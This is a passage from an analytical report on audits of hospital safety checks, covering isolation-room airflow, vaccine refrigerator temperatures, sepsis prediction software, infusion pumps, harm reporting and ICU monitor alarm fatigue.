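In the earliest of these audits, *Evaluation of rooms with negative pressure ventilation used for respiratory isolation*, Fraser, Johnson and colleagues (1993) used smoke sticks to test 115 of the 121 isolation rooms in seven St. Louis hospitals. With the doors closed, air flowed out of 52 of those tested. None of the hospitals tested its rooms routinely, and two had tested airflow for the first time within the previous year. Failure rates differed greatly between hospitals and varied with a hospital's age, size and type. Having an anteroom made no difference to the direction of airflow.

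Sutton, Nicas and colleagues describe another part of the Californian project in *Evaluating the Control of Tuberculosis Among Healthcare Workers*. They found 7 of 25 isolation rooms at positive pressure, and again no hospital regularly checked its equipment. In 26 of 27 rooms, air that might carry the bacteria moved toward the places where staff were likely to stand. Inward flow at the door protects the corridor but does little for a nurse at the bedside, and no pressure monitor would detect air moving toward staff inside the room.

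Some hospitals did much better. Woeltje and colleagues (1997), in *Varied approaches to tuberculosis control in a multihospital system*, report smoke-stick tests of negative-pressure rooms at 11 Midwestern hospitals. At the median hospital 95 percent of the rooms worked, compared with 44 percent at the worst.

In the largest and most recent of these audits, Saravia and colleagues slid the probe of a gauge sensitive to 0.1 pascals under each closed door and recorded a five-second average. Of 672 rooms, 58 (about 9 percent) were at positive pressure.

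| Audit | Rooms tested | Rooms with outward flow or positive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, St. Louis | 115 | 45% |
| Pavelchak and colleagues, New York State | 140 | 38% |
| Sutton and colleagues, California | 25 | 28% |
| Woeltje and colleagues, Midwest | All such rooms at 11 hospitals | 5% at the median hospital, 56% at the worst |
| Saravia and colleagues | 672 | 9% |

The numbers in the table fall over time, and other evidence also points to hospitals improving. The Institute of Medicine describes repeated state inspections of 22 New York City hospitals, in which the share of isolation rooms with negative pressure rose from 51 percent in 1992 to 80 percent in 1994. Saravia and colleagues suggest that hospitals had learned to run their rooms better, but they also mention that they used a better measuring technique and that their hospitals may have had more resources.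 The table can't separate these explanations because no two rows cover the same hospitals.

Hospitals reported even faster improvement. In CDC surveys of 103 hospitals with many tuberculosis patients, the share that said they routinely checked for negative pressure rose from 49 percent in 1992 to 97 percent in 1996. Such answers are not fully reliable, because about half of Maryland's responding hospitals said in 1992 that they routinely checked their rooms, yet inspectors who later visited found rooms that were not working properly.

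### Missing the standard by a little

Saravia and colleagues found that only 32 percent of their rooms met the guideline of 2.5 pascals of negative pressure. Most of the others, roughly 59 percent of all rooms, still drew air inward, but too weakly. About 9 percent were at positive pressure.

Whether those rooms count as failures depends on which year's guideline is applied. The CDC's minimum in 1994 was 0.001 inches of water, according to *Five day evaluation ventilation controls preventing nosocomial transmission tuberculosis*. That is about 0.25 pascals, a tenth of the later figure. A room at 1 pascal would have passed in 1994 and failed a decade later with no change in its airflow. The smoke tests in New York and St. Louis checked only the direction of airflow, so their figures of 38 and 45 percent are not comparable with the 68 percent of rooms that missed the later guideline.

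A weak pressure margin still matters because pressure drifts. Saravia and colleagues cite measurements that Rice and colleagues took in four isolation rooms over two to three months in summer and again in winter. The average difference was 0.3 pascals inward, the correct direction, but individual readings ranged from 1.3 pascals inward to 0.7 outward. An auditor could have passed or failed those rooms depending on the moment of the visit, and the same uncertainty applies to every room in the table. If rooms drift both ways, a single visit can still give a fair estimate of the share failing at any moment, but it will miss many of the rooms that fail at other times in the month.

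Of the 566 rooms with information on monitors, 76 percent, or about 430, had a permanent one. Saravia and colleagues did not test whether rooms with monitors held their pressure better than rooms without, so their data can't settle whether monitors help. But about 457 of the 678 rooms in the whole database fell short of 2.5 pascals, so at least 200 rooms must have had both a monitor and a shortfall. The monitors in those rooms may have shown the shortfall accurately while nobody acted, or had a looser limit than the guideline, or been wrong. Anyone repeating such an audit could find out which by recording each monitor's reading before measuring the pressure with a probe under the door.

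The audit also tested two possible substitutes for a pressure reading. One was the rate at which a room's air is replaced, which explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in pressure across 366 rooms. A hospital therefore learns almost nothing about containment from documenting its air changes.

The other was the rating on a filter. In 93 percent of the ventilation systems, the final filters had the required rating, but when the team counted particles on both sides, 107 of 112 filter banks performed below their rating. HEPA filters should stop at least 99.97 percent of particles, but none of the nine HEPA banks did, and only four stopped at least 99 percent. The team counted finer particles than the standard rating test does, which may explain part of the gap, but they doubted that it explained the whole gap. They suspected that the filters had lost efficiency with use or that air was slipping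 through gaps around the frames, faults that develop after the manufacturer has printed the rating on the label.

### Vaccine refrigerators

Temperature is easier to audit than air pressure because a small electronic recorder can sit beside the installed thermometer for weeks. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012) used this method. The office audits US health department programs, including Vaccines for Children, which supplies free vaccines through about 44,000 providers, including private doctors, public clinics and hospitals.

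In the spring of 2011, the auditors visited 45 providers in the five areas that ordered the most vaccine. They placed a calibrated recorder next to the provider's own thermometer probe in one refrigerator at each site, and did the same in one freezer at 41 of the sites. The recorders took a reading every 15 minutes for two weeks. Refrigerated vaccines have to stay between 35 and 46 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2 to 8 Celsius), and frozen ones at or below 5 degrees (minus 15 Celsius).

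At 34 of the 45 providers, vaccines spent at least five hours outside the required range. Freezers were usually too warm, one of them for 94 percent of the two weeks. Refrigerators tended to be too cold, falling below the range for at least five hours at 19 providers and rising above it at only 4. Eight refrigerators reached freezing point, which can spoil vaccines meant to stay liquid, and one averaged below freezing for the whole period.

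Providers' own logs showed a much smaller share of temperatures outside the range than the auditors' recorders did. Staff had to read and record each thermometer's temperature twice a day. Only 12 of the 45 providers had recorded any temperature outside the range in 2010. Those 12 had logged 74 such readings out of a possible 11,520, or 0.6 percent. On the auditors' recorders, 17 percent of freezer readings and 13 percent of refrigerator readings were outside the range.

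The periods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but two problems probably contributed to the gap. First, checking a refrigerator twice each working day can't detect freezing at 3 a.m. or over a weekend. Second, some temperatures were misreported, which the auditors found by comparing each log entry with their own reading from the same 15-minute interval. One provider recorded 40 degrees, which is within the permitted range, when the auditors' recorder showed 23. At 24 providers, at least one refrigerator entry was off by 5 degrees or more, a large error given that the permitted range is 11 degrees wide.

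The inspector general could not tell whether the thermometers were wrong or staff had written down something other than what they saw. Replacing a thermometer would correct a 17-degree error in the instrument, but staff would need training if, for example, a busy receptionist was copying the previous day's number.

Calibration alone does not seem to have protected the vaccines. At 38 providers, at least one thermometer lacked proof of calibration, and 28 of those providers had five hours or more out of range, as did 6 of the other 7. Seven is too few for a real comparison, but the result makes sense, since an accurate thermometer helps only if somebody responds to its readings. Continuous recorders have the same limitation. They would cover nights and weekends, but somebody still has to look at the recordings, which is presumably why the program's rules already required staff to take two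 readings a day even where a recorder was running.

Some of the audit's findings are milder than the headline result. The threshold for counting a provider was low, since five hours is only 1.5 percent of two weeks. Many excursions were also small. About 92 percent of refrigerator readings were in range or within 1 degree of it, and 93 percent of freezer readings were in range or within 2 degrees. Those margins are about the accuracy of the recorders. The auditors chose providers for variety rather than at random, so the 76 percent does not apply to all 44,000. But the auditors gave two weeks' notice and staff knew the recorders were there, which should have encouraged more care than usual.

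The state and city agencies that ran the program locally also had to inspect providers, but their inspections missed most of the problems. The agencies had visited 25 of the 45 providers within the previous year and found an average of two unmet requirements at each, whereas the federal auditors found six. Two of the 25 kept vaccines in dormitory-style refrigerators, which the program bans because they can't hold a steady temperature. The local inspectors had noted neither, although they had visited one of the two providers less than two months before the audit. Some providers may have fallen out of compliance after the local inspection, but either way the agencies were relying on inaccurate records. In *CDC's Vaccines for Children Program Recipients Did Not Conduct Site Visits* (2023), the same federal office found that agencies had not made the required visits to some providers.

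### How much harm the failures did

A room or refrigerator can fail to meet its standard without harming anyone. The vaccine auditors measured temperatures but did not test the vaccines' strength or the children's immunity. The CDC accepted their recommendations but pointed out that vaccination had cut most of the diseases it targets by at least 90 percent. This decline is good evidence that the vaccines did not fail on a wide scale, but it is weaker evidence about the children who received doses from the worst refrigerators, because a weakened dose may go unnoticed while most other children are immune.

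Officials in New York had found no worker exposed through faulty airflow. Oxtoby said that most workers with tuberculosis had caught it before starting the job, and that the main danger at work was a coughing patient whom nobody yet suspected of having the disease. Staff who entered isolation rooms also wore masks.

The Institute of Medicine's review also points to unsuspected patients, citing a summary of tuberculosis transmission at 21 inpatient facilities before 1993 in which 17 of the episodes involved patients who had not been diagnosed or treated. Many of the reports also mentioned poor ventilation, including isolation rooms at neutral or positive pressure. Several things had usually gone wrong at once, so the reports can't show how many infections working isolation rooms would have prevented.

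After an outbreak, Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta began in 1992 to isolate patients much more readily, trained its doctors, fitted window fans to 90 rooms and introduced better masks. It tested its negative-pressure rooms every three months, and on average 16 percent failed. The share of employees whose skin tests turned positive, a sign of new infection, fell from 3.3 percent in the second half of 1992 to 0.4 percent in the first half of 1994. The hospital changed so much at once that nobody can say what each measure contributed. But the program worked even though some rooms failed, and quarterly testing gave staff regular chances to find the failed rooms.

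The California hospitals also seem to have had a larger problem than room pressure. Eleven percent of isolation rooms lacked negative pressure, but at one of the three hospitals, patients with tuberculosis spent 30 percent of their days outside proper isolation in 1996.

Still, New York officials could have missed exposures when they found none, because they traced the source when a worker's illness came to their attention. Most people infected with tuberculosis do not fall ill, and those who do may take years. The Californian team followed skin tests instead and found that 0.66 percent of workers became infected each year, which would add up to 26 percent over a 45-year career. Some of these infections must have come from outside work, but the hospitals tended to classify an infection as unrelated to work whenever they knew of no contact with a tuberculosis patient. They would probably have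 done so for a clerk infected by air leaking from a room down the corridor.

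## Audits of software that watches patients

An auditor with a smoke tube can check an isolation room's monitor in seconds. Software that watches patients is harder to audit because no quick test shows whether a patient is developing a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Auditors usually decide in retrospect, from the records, which patients had the condition, and then look up what the software flagged. Their results depend heavily on how they define the condition and which warnings they count.

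### The first outside test of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, a University of Michigan team with Andrew Wong as first author published an independent test of it on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team identified sepsis with CDC surveillance criteria and with diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs.

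Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 percent). It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only about 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. A member of the team said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, which makes it hard to tell whether an alert warned of sepsis or only confirmed it late.

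Doctors had already caught many of the cases that the model missed. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 percent of the 1,709 patients it missed still received antibiotics in time. The other 40 percent, plus 183 patients whom the model flagged but who were also treated late, make about 867 late cases. The model therefore caught about 21 percent of the cases where doctors were late, compared with 39 percent of those where they were on time. If late antibiotics count as a miss by the doctors, the correlation between the model's misses and the doctors' is roughly 0.18. This correlation is modest, but it means the model was weakest on the patients who most needed a second check.

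### Warnings that follow the doctors' suspicions

One likely reason for the overlap is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score can rise because of that suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time leaving out more of the model's later predictions.

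| Predictions counted | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 20% | 5% |

The team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would get 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 when all predictions counted and 0.47 when only those made before the first order did. Part of the drop may be due to how little data the model has early in a stay. Still, in 85 percent of cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so a hospital that judged the model on all its predictions would have given it credit for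 many patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

### The second version and its rivals

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. They set the threshold at each system so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

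The new model did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These fell to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The 2021 results are out of date for hospitals that have switched. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still had the old version, while 731 hospitals were using the new one.

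The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients, with no sign of a fault.

The 60 percent figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the team discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, which removed between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the discarded cases count as misses, the model flagged only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, where the share removed was highest. The excluded patients met the sepsis criteria almost on arrival, which left little time for prediction, but their exclusion is still a gap in coverage.

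A more basic problem is that the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors eventually took cultures and gave antibiotics. It therefore did not count sepsis that both the doctors and the software missed, although those cases would reveal the most about how well the two work as a combined check.

Wong and colleagues write that the new model generally performs below the published results of three rival models, COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, but above older bedside scores. Nobody ran the rivals on the same patients, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best.

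*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Three hospitals around Boston ran the new version for eleven weeks in 2024 without showing its scores to staff, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for each true one. When the team judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

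The first method overstates the model's performance. For patients who develop sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis typically go home within five hours, much sooner than those with it, which leaves less time for a false alert. The second method is closer to what nurses experience, because they receive alerts one at a time. However, these hospitals used the untuned model. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a tuned model reached 0.84 with a similar method.

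Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts. They calculate that silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, though the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert first, and the muted period that follows can silence the true alert. A hospital could check for this in its own data by counting how many sepsis cases began during a muted period.

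### How accuracy declines without an alarm

A prediction model relies on patterns in past patients, so it can become less accurate even while its software runs exactly as designed. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A single hospital's patients can change in the same ways over time, for instance if it opens a cancer ward.

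Medical practice changes too. Suppose a model treats an order for a blood lactate test as a warning sign because doctors used to order one only when they were worried. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the order is no longer much help in identifying who is ill, but the model still adds points to the patient's risk score for it.

None of this produces an error message, and even the number of alerts may stay the same. If 20 of every 100 alerts used to be true and now only 10 are, a manager who tracks the weekly total will see no change. To notice the decline, somebody has to keep comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

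That comparison is also difficult because alerts affect the outcomes used to judge them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert will look false. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. Sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to historical levels after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small there. But they followed one site for only two months after launch and none for as long as a year and a half, so they could not show what happens over many years.

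### How many hospitals check their models

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey. About 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61 percent of those had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Only 44 percent had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without reporting any local test of accuracy.

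Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used their record vendor's. Yet a hospital that buys a model developed on other hospitals' patients has more reason to test it. Hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to test their models.

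ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most said they evaluated accuracy and bias and monitored models after installing them, but fewer did so for most or all of their models. A hospital can therefore truthfully report that it evaluates its AI even if it does not check its sepsis model. The survey also relies on hospitals' own answers, which may be no more reliable than those Maryland's hospitals gave about checking their isolation rooms.

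### Smart infusion pumps

A "smart" infusion pump checks the rate a nurse enters against the limits for that drug in the hospital's drug library. It can catch a tenfold overdose, but it cannot detect a wrong rate that falls within the limits.

In *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, Schnock and colleagues (2017) studied ten US hospitals that used smart pumps. Pairs of observers compared 1,164 infusions in progress with the doctors' orders and each hospital's rules. They found at least one error in 699 infusions, or 60 percent.

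Most of these errors were minor, and many were breaches of hospital policy, such as an incomplete label. In *'Smart' intravenous pumps*, an editorial on the study, Franklin (2016) points out that only 5 of the 1,691 errors were potentially harmful, affecting 0.4 percent of infusions. Four would have required extra monitoring to rule out harm, and one was likely to cause temporary harm. Two of the five were wrong rates, two were omitted drugs and one was an expired drug. A check on the infusion rate could have stopped at most the two wrong rates.

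Rule violations still matter when they disable the check. Staff bypassed the pump or its drug library in 0 to 38 percent of infusions, depending on the hospital, which left the pump with no limits to apply. Other violations, such as leaving the start time off a label when the computer already records it, are better evidence of a redundant rule than of a safety problem. The 0.4 percent figure may be too low because observers could not see whether a bag's contents matched its label. All ten hospitals had also volunteered.

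*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports similar results from 16 English hospital trusts. Of 2,008 infusions, observers judged 1.1 percent potentially harmful and found harmless discrepancies in about half.

Fixing common errors does not necessarily reduce dangerous ones. Schnock's team later introduced a package of safety measures at nine hospitals. According to the abstract reproduced by IVTeam, there were fewer errors overall, but the rate of potentially harmful ones did not change. Because harmful errors are so rare, though, a study of that size could easily miss a real improvement.

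### Harm that hospitals did not record

When a pump or a sepsis model fails to warn, the hospital may learn of the failure only because someone notices that a patient has been harmed and records it. Hospital incident reporting relies mainly on people, and it is often the last check on automated systems.

The HHS inspector general's office, which also audited the vaccine refrigerators, tested this check in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Nurses had screened the medical records of a sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and physicians had reviewed the suspicious ones, identifying 299 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up each event.

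Hospitals had captured only 94 of the 266 patient harm events for which they gave answers, according to Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that hospitals had missed 49 percent of events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent, so the share missed could be as high as 65 percent.

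Staff did not regard 46 percent of the missed events as harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff could not separate the harm from the patient's illness in 20 percent, and reporting was not standard practice in 16 percent. Staff said their systems should have captured only 8 percent of the missed events. By the hospitals' own definitions, most of the missed events were not reporting failures, so reminding staff to file more reports would do little unless the definitions changed. Hospitals were also no better at capturing serious harm than temporary harm.

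In 2012, the same office had found that hospitals missed 86 percent of harm events. Maxwell takes the drop to 49 percent as a sign of improvement. Some of the drop may have occurred because the later audit included other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent of the captured events, and reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent.

Of 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17 and made changes after 11. A hospital could therefore record harm caused by a faulty monitor without discovering the fault.

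### Continuous monitoring at Dartmouth

Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire has had better results from automated monitoring. On ordinary wards, a nurse typically looks after four or five patients and checks their vital signs every four to eight hours. If a patient's breathing fails between checks, staff may not notice for hours.

Dartmouth gave patients on these wards a sensor that continuously measures their blood oxygen. According to *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023), Dartmouth set the alarm at an oxygen saturation of 80 percent, lower than the 90 or 92 percent often used in intensive care units, and added a 15-second delay so that brief dips would not set it off. The system alerts only the staff responsible for that patient. These settings cut audible alarms from 83 to 4.2 per 24 hours of monitoring.

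George Blike, an anesthesiologist who helped design the system, compares it to an airbag, which should not go off when a driver just brakes hard. Nurses helped choose the settings. Blike's colleague Susan McGrath recalls in PSNet's *In Conversation with... Susan McGrath, PhD and George Blike, MD* (2023) that he wanted a limit below 80 percent and the nurses asked for a higher one.

The death rate from opioid painkillers suppressing patients' breathing was 0.02 percent without the monitoring and 0.0009 percent with it, or about 20 and 1 per 100,000. This is stronger evidence than a drop in alarms, which a hospital could achieve by switching them off. But the system's developers did the evaluation, and they reviewed past cases, so other changes in care may have contributed. There were also few deaths to compare, and the difference was only moderately statistically significant (p = 0.03).

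Opioids are a favorable test of the sensor, because they can stop people breathing and doctors can reverse their effects within minutes. The sensor is less suited to conditions that leave blood oxygen normal until late. Extra oxygen can also keep the reading high for a while in a patient who is breathing too little. McGrath and Blike are open to recording other vital signs, but they advise setting alarms on no more than two, because each added alarm brings more interruptions.

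McGrath also opposes using risk scores to decide who gets a sensor, because even the best would leave out 15 to 20 percent of the patients who go on to deteriorate. Monitoring the whole ward avoids that gap, but the alarm comes late. A patient whose oxygen settles at 84 percent, well below normal, will not set off an alarm with a limit of 80, so nurses still have to do their rounds.

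## Alarm records and staff responses in hospitals

Dartmouth's ward monitors sound about four times a day for each patient, and monitors in intensive care sound far more often. The monitors log their alarms, so the alarms are easy to count, but their effect on the people who hear them is harder to determine.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) provides one of the fullest counts of hospital monitor alarms. It covers every alarm from the 77 beds in the five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013, and includes all 461 patients treated there that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

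Four nurses with doctorates then reviewed 12,671 alarms of the six heart-rhythm types that the hospital considered important enough to sound. For each alarm they looked at seven leads, which are simultaneous traces of the heart's electrical activity from different angles. If the traces weren't conclusive, they also looked at blood pressure and oxygen readings. The nurses found that 88.8 percent of the 12,671 alarms were false. When two of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent.

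| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (the lower chambers set a moderate pace) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (the lower chambers set a slow pace) | 1,260 | 97% |

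The 88.8 percent false-alarm rate applies only to the 12,671 alarms the nurses reviewed, about 3 percent of the audible alarms. One patient produced 5,725 of those, or 45 percent. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were as well. Like any study of alarm logs, the review can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Why the monitors sounded so often

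The patient with 5,725 alarms had a heart condition that made each beat look very small in most leads, but not in the one from the chest electrode. The software missed many of the beats and reported that the heart had slowed or stopped. This problem was common in false alarms for asystole, the absence of a heartbeat. In 91 percent of those the team checked for it, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The monitor had the information it needed to avoid the alarm but did not use every lead.

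Movement caused other false alarms. In one case, six of the seven leads showed what looked like ventricular tachycardia, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, and did not include the one with the normal heartbeat, so a nurse who checked the alarm against the screen would have seen the same false rhythm.

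Staff could have prevented some alarms by adjusting the settings. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody changed the monitor's upper limit from the hospital's default of 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over the patient's six-day stay, and 15,433 of those alarms were for a high heart rate. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, and without it the software can misclassify paced beats as an abnormal rhythm.

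Hospital policy and medical history also contributed. The manufacturer's default for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital had made it an audible warning, even though guidelines call for no treatment. Extra heartbeats from the lower chambers accounted for 854,901 alarms, a third of the total, though in San Francisco these were silent. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs. In 1989 a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but the alarms remained.

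Many of the true alarms required no action. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia 502 times, but 334 of those alarms came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended every episode. Of the other 168 alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with orders not to resuscitate. Staff therefore had to pick out 12 emergencies from 3,861 alarms for this rhythm, or about 1 in 320.

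### When a poor signal switches off detection

When a monitor receives a noisy heart signal, it first displays a silent "Artifact" message. The San Francisco monitors did this 538,277 times in the month. If the noise continues, the monitor enters "arrhythmia suspend" and stops detecting abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. If the patient's heart then starts to fibrillate, no rhythm alarm will sound, even though the patient is connected to a working monitor.

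When rhythm detection is off, the monitor sounds a continuous foghorn tone, which the hospital cannot change. But the same tone also signals several less serious faults, such as a blood pressure cuff taking more than three minutes over a reading. A nurse who has often heard the tone because of a slow cuff may not hurry to respond when rhythm detection is off.

Drew and colleagues count these suspensions together with all other technical alarms, so their totals do not show how long patients went without rhythm detection. A hospital could calculate this from its own logs by adding up the length of each suspension. The result would measure danger more directly than the number of alarms does. The team also suggests that staff might change a patient's electrodes as soon as the silent message appears, before detection stops, but nobody had tested this. New electrodes would not help if the problem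 came from the patient moving.

### Newer counts

The San Francisco data are from 2013. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* (Poncette, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 93 days of logs from 2019 from a 21-bed surgical unit in Germany. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) counted 600,452 monitor alarms in a 27-bed heart and lung unit in Australia during October 2019.

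| Study | Data from | Alarms counted | Per bed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | March 2013 | Audible monitor alarms | 187 |
| Drew and colleagues | March 2013 | All monitor alarms, including silent messages | About 1,250 |
| Poncette and colleagues | 2019 | Alarms in the monitoring system's log | 153 |
| Tronstad and colleagues | October 2019 | Alarms in the monitoring system's log | About 980 |

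The studies counted different things, so these figures do not show a trend. Technical alarms made up 31 percent of the San Francisco total but only 3 percent of the German one, which suggests that the German log left out many minor signal messages. The Australian team also estimated ventilator alarms from the logs of seven machines, and including them would bring its total to about 1,250 alarms a day.

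Alarms also arrive unevenly, which averages don't show. Poncette and colleagues defined an alarm flood as ten or more alarms at one bed within ten minutes, and found about 70 floods a day across the unit. A nurse can probably handle 150 alarms spread evenly over 24 hours more easily than 20 in ten minutes while another patient needs attention.

Tronstad and colleagues report that staff "actioned" 5 percent of the monitor alarms, but they do not explain how they determined this. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that two thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in that unit's logs ended without anyone silencing them. The paper notes that a log does not show whether the baby recovered alone or because a nurse had turned up the oxygen. A nurse who looks at a patient and rightly decides to do nothing may also leave no trace. The 5 percent therefore can't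 be read as the share of alarms that staff noticed.

### Measuring how staff respond

An alarm count measures how many alarms staff are exposed to, but demonstrating alarm fatigue requires showing that this exposure changes how they respond. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues searched for research published between 1980 and April 2015 and found 24 observational studies, all but one of which covered only one hospital. The share of alarms that called for action ranged from less than 1 percent to 36 percent. Nine of the studies examined staff responses, but only two tested whether responses slowed as alarms increased.

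The first, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013), covered oxygen alarms on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. This is weak support for alarm fatigue because the gap is only 12 seconds, patients with a moderate number of alarms got the fastest response (42.3 seconds), and the researchers found no link between response time and the number of false alarms.

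In the second study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. They used up to six cameras in patients' rooms and held half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. Only 13 percent of the alarms about a child's condition were actionable in intensive care, and only 1 percent were on the ward.

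The team then examined potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times in minutes. The modeled times come from a statistical model fitted to the whole range of responses.

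| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modeled | Ward, median | Ward, modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the modeled and median response times both rise steeply with the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the modeled time doubles, but the median after 80 or more alarms is the shortest of the three ward medians. The modeled increase reflects some very slow responses in that row, where nurses took nearly an hour or longer to answer a quarter of the alarms. The row covers only 58 ward alarms, which may have come from very few children.

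The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so other explanations are possible. A nurse with a heavier workload may have patients with more alarms and also take longer to reach them. A nurse who has just seen a restless toddler repeatedly dislodge a sensor has good reason not to rush back. Being filmed could also have affected the nurses' behavior, though only 4 of the 36 said it had made them faster. All sessions took place on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., so the study did not cover nights.

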